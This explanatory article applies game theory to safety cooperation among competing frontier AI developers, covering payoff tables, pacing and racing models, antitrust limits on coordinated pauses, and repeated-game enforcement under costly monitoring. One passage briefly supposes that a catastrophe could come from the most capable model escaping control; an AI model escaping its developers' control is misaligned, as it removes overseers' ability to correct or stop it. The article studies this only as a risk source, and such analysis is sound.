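# Safety cooperation among competing AI developers under verification costs and antitrust limits

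## AI developers, safety norms and the incentive to break them

Safety cooperation among AI developers means that companies competing to build the most capable models follow common safety standards. They test a model before release, guard it against theft and misuse, and slow down when their safeguards fall behind what their models can do. They may all be safer if they all keep these standards, but each can gain by being slightly less strict than its rivals. Cooperation is harder still because a company can learn what a rival does inside its data centres only at some expense, and because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on.

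Only a few companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted four "biggest AI labs", which all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours one Saturday in September 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists the executives who spoke up: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok. The same article counts Microsoft among the top labs, and Meta also trains large models, so the group has no exact boundary.

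### Three kinds of norm and what they cost

A safety norm is a standard of conduct, written or unwritten, that developers expect of one another. Many developers write their norms into a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. Some norms call for testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and publishing the results. Others concern safeguards and security, such as running classifiers (programs that detect misuse) alongside a model and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run). The most demanding norms limit the speed of development. Developers race when they develop at full speed, and pace when they hold the growth of capability to what their safety work can support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and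 letting outsiders confirm that the work is done, rather than ending training.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 contains an example of each kind, and each required the company to give something up. On testing, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. Meanwhile, some of its staff had to work without a tool the company had already paid to build. On safeguards and security, it moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and monitoring. On speed, it delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports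 that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. A rival that did none of this could keep its engineers on capability work, give its staff full access to new models sooner and start pretraining without the delay.

Disclosure has drawbacks besides its financial cost. The blogger thezvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain things that are embarrassing for the company or alarming to the public. A company can avoid these reactions by publishing a less detailed report.

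It is uncertain how much all this sets a developer back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter piece, collects evidence on both sides. Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list many risks in such documents, but they are legally liable for false statements there, so the warning is stronger evidence than an essay. Amodei wrote the same month that by holding the model Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." On the other hand, Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the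 delay, though they clearly did not panic. Anthropic also kept its smaller research projects going, and Amodei expects this to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

A developer that keeps a safety norm may lose less than its delayed projects suggest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits choose a company for its responsible practices and tell the companies they turned down why, which leads those companies to take an interest in the same practices. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, and he gives no figures. He also acknowledges that commercial competition drives a very real race to the bottom.

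### The payoff table

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model this problem with two developers. Each either restrains itself, by keeping the norm, or races. A developer has four possible results, labelled T if it races while its rival restrains itself, C if both restrain themselves, R if both race, and S if it restrains itself while its rival races.

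The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns numbers to these letters in a model of two countries that can each pause or advance their AI programmes. The table below applies his numbers to two firms. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2.5, 2.5 (both get C) | 0.6, 3.2 (A gets S, B gets T) |
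| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 (A gets T, B gets S) | 1.0, 1.0 (both get R) |

If B restrains, A gets 2.5 by restraining and 3.2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0.6 by restraining and 1.0 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, by 0.7 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1.0 each, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had restrained.

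Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If both developers show restraint, either one could raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing instead. Any game with the payoff order T > C > R > S is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the philosopher Amanda Askell and her co-authors, who described the competition over AI safety in much the same terms, as a "collective action problem".

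Gan builds each payoff from what a player can expect to keep if no catastrophe happens, less the cost of its programme. Survival is worth 1 to each player. Control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead alone and takes it all. The chance of a catastrophe, which would wipe out everything for both, is 10 percent if both restrain, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and restraint 0.2. The four payoffs follow:

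- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

None of these inputs is an estimate. Gan says no evidence guides his values for survival and control, and he calls the others illustrative. The values are even less reliable when applied to firms instead of countries, because "control" in his model means a state's strategic position, which he distinguishes from a commercial prize. The order of the four payoffs, and the reasoning that depends on it, can still apply to firms.

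That order can change to an assurance game's, in which each player prefers restraint as long as the other restrains too, so C is larger than T, while R is still larger than S. Gan's formulas produce this order if a single racing developer is as dangerous as two. Raising the figure for the case where one races from 20 to 40 percent lowers T from 3.2 to 2.2, below the 2.5 from mutual restraint, and lowers S to 0.4. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, because neither developer gains by switching alone. A developer's best choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. With these numbers, A does better by restraining only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to restrain. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing even when it is certain that B will restrain.

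So it matters which game developers are in, and their public statements do not settle it. In a 2026 essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would make this offer sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make it, because it would get the payoff of 3.2 if a rival believed the offer and stopped first. Tech Trenches read the offer cynically, as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep because some rival would always refuse.

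The evidence from past conduct is not much clearer. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months, and no lab did. Felstead attributes this to the dilemma, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei argues instead that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment by studying them, so the labs would have gained little from the extra time even if all of them had paused. On his account, the episode did not test whether the labs trusted each other.

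Anthropic's six-week delay also does not fit the table well, because the company delayed without any promise from rivals. The table has only two choices, but a company can slow down by different amounts. It can slow down a little for its own reasons, such as protecting its weights from theft, and still be unwilling to slow down a lot unless others do. A small slowdown is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would make a large one alone.

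### Costly checking and antitrust law

Developers that would all prefer mutual restraint still need a way to know that their rivals are practicing it. Monitoring is any activity that produces information about whether another party is keeping to a norm, and verification is monitoring that yields evidence good enough for a rival to act on. Both are expensive, partly because much of what matters happens on models that no outsider has seen. According to Ya Libnan, many people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic think the strongest models inside their companies have become too dangerous to release, and a rival who watches only the products on sale learns little about those models. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, so no outsider can confirm that the date moved. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors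 with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and records. They would have to judge training processes as well as finished models, which requires skills much like those of the developer's own staff. They would also need access that companies have so far granted only in part. Companies have intellectual property to protect, thezvi notes, which makes the arrangement "expensive and annoying". The expense makes cooperation harder, because in Gan's model an agreement can hold only if the monitoring it needs costs each side no more than that side gains from mutual restraint.

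Antitrust law matters because the most direct remedy for the dilemma is an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, which is also what a cartel makes. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop specified work under the same conditions. Felstead argues that a court could treat such a pause as a limit on output and condemn it under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, without hearing the safety case for it. A developer that slows down on its own makes no agreement and runs little legal risk, but he thinks it also achieves little. There are good grounds for being suspicious of agreements to limit competition. Even OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for shared safety standards, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI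 Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that governments may need to grant limited antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The dispute was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law already leaves enough room for such cooperation.

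### Four conditions for a lasting norm

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns of that summer were a good first step but that frontier AI development needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Such a norm can last among competitors only if four conditions hold.

1. Restraint pays. Each developer gets more when all restrain than when all race: in the table, 2.5 against 1.0.
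2. Violations are answered. A developer that breaks the norm expects its rivals to find out and respond before its lead becomes decisive, so that it ends up nearer to 1.0 than to 3.2.
3. Checking is affordable. The monitoring that makes discovery likely enough costs each developer less than the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint.
4. The arrangement is lawful. Developers can adopt it, and respond to violations of it, without making an agreement that antitrust law forbids.

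Changes that make a safety agreement easier to enforce can also make it less worthwhile or legally riskier. More inspectors make a secret violation riskier, but their cost reduces the gain that made restraint worthwhile. The legal conflict is sharper. Firm commitments, duties to notify one another, verification and penalties for defectors would make a pause hold, but Felstead observes that they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

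## Whether restraint pays when every developer shares the risk

Developers gain from mutual restraint only if a race would harm them more than it benefits them. That depends on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, how much of the damage falls on the developer that causes it, and how much a developer can gain by finishing first.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People who describe AI development as an arms race usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even if its rivals hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, rejects the comparison. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who was writing about the American and Chinese governments when he called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. His reasoning also applies to two companies if each expects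 to profit from racing while the other waits.

That expectation is doubtful if a catastrophe would strike the winner too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to a developer, winning the race is worth W, and a catastrophe is worth −D. If a lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability p, racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D). That cutoff is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. Above the cutoff, the payoff from racing alone (T) is smaller than the payoff from mutual restraint (C). The payoff when both race (R) is still larger than the payoff from holding back alone (S), because a developer that holds back while its rival races gives up its chance of the prize and remains exposed to the rival's catastrophe. Developers are then in an assurance game, in which each does better to hold back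 if its rival does and to race if its rival races.

The cutoff depends heavily on how much a developer values winning relative to surviving. Gan's model of two countries assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to sole control. With those values, T stays above C until a lone racer's chance of causing a catastrophe passes 34 percent. Two people who both put that chance at 20 percent can therefore disagree about whether T exceeds C, because one of them cares more about winning.

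Company leaders sometimes talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These answers, like Anthropic's offer to pause if its rivals did, do not show which game a company is in.

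### What makes restraint more attractive

Developers can also change the game they are in. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, list five factors that favour cooperation. Let q be the probability that a developer gives to its rival's restraint. Restraint is the better choice when

q × C + (1 − q) × S > q × T + (1 − q) × R.

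Each factor acts on one term of this comparison.

| Factor | Meaning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that rivals will restrain themselves | q rises |
| Shared upside | Larger gains from mutual restraint | C rises |
| Low exposure | Smaller losses from restraint that rivals do not return | S rises |
| Low advantage | Smaller gains from racing while rivals hold back | T falls |
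| Shared downside | Larger losses from a mutual race | R falls |

Trust alone is of little use in Gan's prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains more by racing against a restrained rival than against a racing one, so more trust only makes racing more tempting. Once T has fallen below C, trust can decide the outcome. Liability, fines and safety-conscious customers therefore matter because they change the payoffs themselves. Askell and colleagues use them to explain why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. A drug company pays for much of the harm that an unsafe product does. They doubt that AI companies would pay for as much of the harm they cause, because customers can hardly judge how safe a model is and a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could cover.

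They also doubt that arriving first is worth a lot, which the whole dispute assumes. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. If that held for frontier AI, T would be low and developers would have less reason to race. But a sudden leap in capability could give one company a lead that its rivals never close, and then it would have little reason to fear their response.

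### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

A table with four fixed payoffs leaves out time, which matters because safety research progresses while developers wait. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard (the rate at which catastrophe arrives) that stays level or rises as the distance grows. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

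Until then, a firm's development raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate β, so if both race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. Suppose both firms are at the threshold, each earns a profit of 1 a year, and both discount future profits at a yearly rate r, which must be larger than α − β.

- If both pace, they develop at speed g. Their profits grow at g(α − β) with no risk, so C = 1/(r − g(α − β)).
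- If both race, their profits grow at α − β until a catastrophe ends them. With a hazard of λ, R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, that is, when r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the risk the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. Because the true hazard may rise during a race, λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give a race from the threshold the same value as it has under the true hazard.

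For example, let safety advance at half of full speed, so g = 0.5, and let α − β = 0.10. Racing firms increase their profits by 10 percent a year and pacing firms by 5 percent. The cutoff is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year. With a discount rate of 0.12, pacing is worth 14.3 years of current profit. Racing is worth 25 years of current profit if the effective hazard is 0.02, but only 10 if it is 0.08. These numbers are illustrative, and Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate any of them. The cutoff reflects only the firms' own lost profits, so a firm that cared about the harm to everyone else would choose pacing at a lower hazard.

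Both firms may race even when both would prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the threshold, and neither firm can gain by changing its plan from any position. They compare a racing plan, under which both firms always develop at full speed, with a pacing plan. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races to catch up, the leader may wait for it, and two level firms at the threshold advance together at speed g. The cutoff at which racing stops being an equilibrium depends on α as well as α − β, so the example below sets α = 0.20 and β = 0.10.

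| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium plans |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.10 | Pacing only |

At a low hazard, pacing fails because a firm can always secure at least R by racing forever, since its rival can never pull ahead. If R is larger than C, the firm has no reason to pace. When C is larger, a firm that starts racing gains little, because its rival sees this at once and races too. This reduces the temptation payoff T, which drives the prisoner's dilemma, to about R. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models for a while.

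Firms can keep racing at a hazard where both would be better off pacing, because a firm loses more profit by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, but regains (1 − g)β if its rival slows too. In one numerical example, the effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. A leader that waits for a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Above the upper cutoff, the risk is high enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival never does.

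So the objection to the arms-race view is right about the middle range of this model, where developers are in an assurance game. Fiercer competition widens that range. If α were 0.50 and β 0.40, the lower cutoff would still be 0.05, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.25. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because pacing firms then have to hold back less. With the original α and β and a constant hazard above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first cutoff from 0.05 to 0.02 and the second from 0.10 to 0.04.

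Whether the pacing plan works also depends on where the firms start. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the plan, because waiting would mean a long period without growth while its existing models remained dangerous. Firms that want to pace therefore do better to start before their models' capabilities far exceed their safeguards.

### A commercial prize among three labs

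More than two companies compete at the frontier, for market leadership as well as current profits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, every lab keeps its enterprise value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies them by 2.5.

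Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, which lowers the hazard. Gan calculates how large this reduction must be before the labs will accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every lab alike, they lose only a month's discounting of 0.25 percent, so they accept the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least that much. A lab that chooses alone asks for more, for two reasons:

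- It does not count all the hazard. By waiting alone, it slows only its own third of the industry's hazard. The other two labs become safer as well, but their gain is nothing to it. Its requirement rises to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent.
- It may lose the prize. Each month of delay worsens its odds against two rivals, which adds 7.5 percent.

These add up to about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the requirement under a common rule. The labs therefore skip months of delay that all three would accept if they decided together.

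Gan applies the model to two levels of risk at full speed. He does not say how long the takeoff period lasts under a common rule in the 25 percent case, but his formula for arrival dates implies about 48 months.

| | 75 percent risk | 25 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period in a race | 18 months | 18 months |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
| Computing power for capability research, race | 50% | 50% |
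| Computing power for capability research, common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Part of the risk gap due to the prize (average) | 65% | 44% |

The last row shows how much of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule comes from the prize and how much from the uncounted hazard. The split depends on which Gan removes from the model first, so the table gives the average of both orders. At 75 percent, the prize accounts for most of the difference, and at 25 percent, the uncounted hazard accounts for slightly more than half.

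Most inputs to these results are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that 5 percent of it goes to safety and that the prize is half of the industry's final value. He also assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, and sets the value of a lead so that they choose that share. His model is therefore not evidence that labs race this hard, and the large part of the 8.3 percent that he attributes to the prize mostly follows from that choice. The 69 months is calculated rather than assumed, but it comes from a common rule under which labs spend 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research, which is nearly a halt. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best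 one would lower the risk from 75 to 47 percent.

The 25 percent case is closer to common estimates but may still be high. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these do not assume a takeoff at full speed. Below about 12 percent, the labs in his model would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even if there were no prize for arriving first.

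### Whether one racer is as dangerous as three

Gan does not list the payoffs T, C, R and S, but they follow from his formula if each lab can choose only between the racing share and the common-rule share. The payoffs below are multiples of a lab's enterprise value. A lab gets T if it races while the other two restrain themselves, and S if it restrains itself while the other two race.

| Risk at full speed | T | C | R | S |
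|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 25 percent | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The payoffs in both rows are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, even at a risk of 75 percent. The gain from mutual restraint shrinks from 1.1 to 0.3 as the risk falls, which leaves less to spend on monitoring.

This result differs from the claim that a high shared risk produces an assurance game because the two models add up the danger differently. In Gan's model, every lab contributes a third of the hazard, so a lone racer is much less dangerous than three. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm's capability matters, so one racer creates all the risk. If a lone racer in Gan's model created as much hazard as all three labs racing together, T would fall to 0.9 in the 75 percent case and 1.6 in the 25 percent case. Both values are below C, so the labs would be in an assurance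 game.

So the game that developers are in depends partly on where a catastrophe would come from. If the main danger is that the most capable model escapes control, one racer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the danger is mostly accidents, thefts and misuse that could happen at any lab, each additional racer adds to the risk. Both dangers are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

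The two models also differ in timing. Labs in Gan's model set their research shares once and cannot respond when a rival speeds up, so a lab that defects keeps its gain. Real developers can respond, though perhaps not quickly enough to prevent that gain.

### More labs, open publication and restraint by one lab

The number of labs changes how hard each one races. With two labs in Gan's 75 percent case, each spends 11 percent of its computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each spends 95 percent, the model's maximum, and the chance rises to 81 percent. Each new lab is another rival from which the others can win the prize. These figures assume that a new lab splits the industry's hazard into smaller shares. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, an extra lab can make the others race less hard, but the total risk still rises in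 every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. The paper also finds a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) has a negative expected value for them. In such a market, evidence of that negative value would not be enough to stop the race.

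Fully open publication would have the opposite effect in Gan's model, slowing labs to the coordinated pace without a rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier, and no lab could improve its chance of winning the prize by moving faster. A lab's research would bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so the two would have the same relative weight in the lab's decisions as under a common rule. Real publication is much less open. A lab that releases findings months late has a lead in the meantime, and labs can keep their best findings private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

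One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Gan calculates its effect only for the 75 percent case:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk with all labs restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, the lone lab achieves between 27 and 30 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound everyone. A fall from 75 to 57 percent would still benefit the public greatly. But by Gan's odds formula, a lab that slows to 0.06 percent reduces its chance of the prize from one-third to about 1 percent. He expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 either, because its signatories may still develop as fast as they like.

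Better safety research has a mixed effect on restraint. In Gan's model, if each month of it produced 25 percent more knowledge and the labs kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. The labs instead raise that share to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. In the two-firm model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. The results differ because safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous in Gan's model, while in the two-firm model it raises the level of capability that firms can reach without any risk.

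### Distrust, disputed risks and outsiders

All these results assume that developers respond sensibly to risks they agree on. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, relaxes part of that assumption by letting each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. Stopping is permanent in this model, and both firms would prefer to stop from the start if the other did too. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. An endless race between two sensible firms becomes unlikely only when trust is high. A shared interest in avoiding catastrophe therefore does not guarantee that firms will stop, even when both are willing to.

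Trust is harder to establish among more developers. Suppose one racer is enough to ruin restraint for everyone, and a developer needs to be two-thirds sure that nobody will race. If it is 80 percent sure of each of three rivals, and their choices are independent, it is only 51 percent sure of all three, so it races. Good information can help. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their argument that firms will stop at a certain level of technology extends beyond two firms when firms see each other's decisions immediately. Each firm that stops knows the rest will see it, and once all the others have stopped, the last firm prefers to stop too.

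Information about who is ahead helps less reliably. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the developer with the best performance always wins, and, as Askell and colleagues report, front-runners take more risks when a competitor is close behind. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to that model. Its players are states, but the same mathematics applies to two competing developers. Players compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. Making capabilities public lowers the overall risk unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. Rival AI companies could therefore race harder after publishing their capabilities if they find that they are almost level.

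Disagreement about the risk can also undo restraint. In the two-firm example with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.10, suppose one firm believes that the effective hazard is 0.03 and the other that it is 0.08. The first expects more from racing than from pacing, so it races. The second would rather that both paced, but at 0.08 it still does better to race against a rival that will not slow down, so both race. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that a less cautious company sees less reason to return its rivals' restraint, and that the cautious ones expect this. Shared tests of what models can do could therefore help cooperation even if companies learned nothing from them about each other's conduct.

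The models also fix the number of developers at the start, but restraint gives outsiders time to catch up. In the two-firm model, a follower at full speed closes the gap at a rate of 1 − g. With g = 0.5, a newcomer one year of full-speed work behind would catch up with the pacing leaders in two years. If it then kept racing, it would set the frontier and the risk for everyone, and the leaders would be left with S instead of C. Two years of added safety research may still be worthwhile, but an arrangement among today's leaders would have to bring in the newcomer before those years ended. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some conditions, as can mergers among the firms already racing.

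## How repeated dealing can hold a safety norm in place

Developers release new models year after year and choose between restraint and racing each time, so a developer that breaks a safety norm will face the same rivals again. If those rivals would then drop the norm too, each developer has something to lose by breaking it, and restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The threat of a permanent race

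In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice in every period. Suppose two developers repeatedly play the game from the payoff table, with payoffs of T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6 in each period. Gan meant these numbers for a single choice. Using them as payoffs per period is a simplification, because a catastrophe in one period would also destroy the payoffs of every later period.

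The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one period later and 0.81 if it arrives after two. A payoff of 1 in every period from now on adds up to 1/(1 − δ), which is 10.

Now suppose both developers restrain themselves until either one races, and then both race forever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. Keeping the norm is worth C/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings T once and R in every later period. Keeping the norm is therefore at least as good if

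C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

Restraint can last if each developer gives the next period at least about a third as much weight as the present one. If that weight, δ, is 0.9, keeping the norm is worth 25 to a developer, while breaking it is worth 12.2 (3.2 immediately and 9 from later periods). The threat to race after a rival breaks the norm is also credible, because a developer whose rival is racing gets more by racing (1.0) than by holding back (0.6).

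A period in this calculation is the time a rival needs to notice a violation and respond. If that takes three years, the violator collects three years of extra profit before its losses begin, and δ is the weight it gives to payoffs three years away. Slow responses therefore make the norm harder to sustain.

### When violations stay hidden

Rivals may not notice a violation at all for a while. Suppose that a violation continues until the rival discovers it, which happens with probability q in each period. Let V be the total value of violating. The violator gets T now. In the next period it faces a permanent race with probability q, and otherwise it is back where it started:

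V = T + δ[qR/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V].

Keeping the norm is at least as good if V is no larger than C/(1 − δ). Solving for q gives

q ≥ (T − C)(1 − δ)/(δ(C − R)).

The required chance of discovery depends heavily on how much the developer cares about the future:

| Discount factor | Required chance of discovery per period | Average time to discovery at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 19 periods |
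| 0.5 | 47% | 2.1 periods |
| 0.45 | 57% | 1.8 periods |
| 0.32 | nearly 100% | 1 period |

At δ = 0.9, a developer would do better to keep the norm even if it expected a violation to go unnoticed for 19 periods, because discovery would reduce its payoff by 1.5 in every period afterwards.

The 0.45 row shows a patient developer in a contest that may soon end. If the contest has only a 50 percent chance of continuing for another period, the developer gives the next period's payoff half its usual weight, so δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The required chance of discovery rises from 5 to 57 percent, although the developer is as patient as before.

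Checking more often does not necessarily help. With these payoffs, q must be at least 0.47 times the developer's interest rate per period, (1 − δ)/δ. Dividing a year into months lowers that rate, but if each monthly check is also a twelfth as likely to find anything, the condition is about as hard to meet as before. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a more general limit on how strong players' incentives can be, which depends on discounting, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary while everyone cooperates. How much patience a norm requires therefore depends on how good the information is, and better information usually costs more.

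### Bad luck that looks like cheating

A developer can also suspect a rival that has done nothing wrong. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) examines the same difficulty among firms that would all profit from high prices but often fail to keep them high. A seller can publicly charge the agreed price and secretly offer discounts. Its competitors see only that they are losing customers, which also happens when demand is weak. Stigler concluded that policing such an agreement is "a problem in the theory of information".

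*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) explains the idea with a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20 may just be unlucky. Chance alone would produce at least 20 losses about 8 percent of the time, at least 40 losses in 100 rounds about 2 percent of the time, and at least 400 in 1,000 practically never. It takes many observations to tell cheating from bad luck, and AI developers have few. A frontier developer may release only a handful of major models a year, and a surprisingly strong one could result from breaking a limit on training or from a good idea.

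Waiting for proof gives a violator more time, but acting early means punishing some innocent rivals. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter published a model of firms that face this choice. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, describes its setting. Firms cannot see how much their competitors produce. They all see the market price, which falls when a competitor secretly produces more and also when demand is low. In Green and Porter's solution, a price below a certain level sets off a price war of fixed length, after which the firms go back to cooperating. Nobody cheats in this solution, so low demand causes every price war. The firms know this but have to fight anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they excused every low price.

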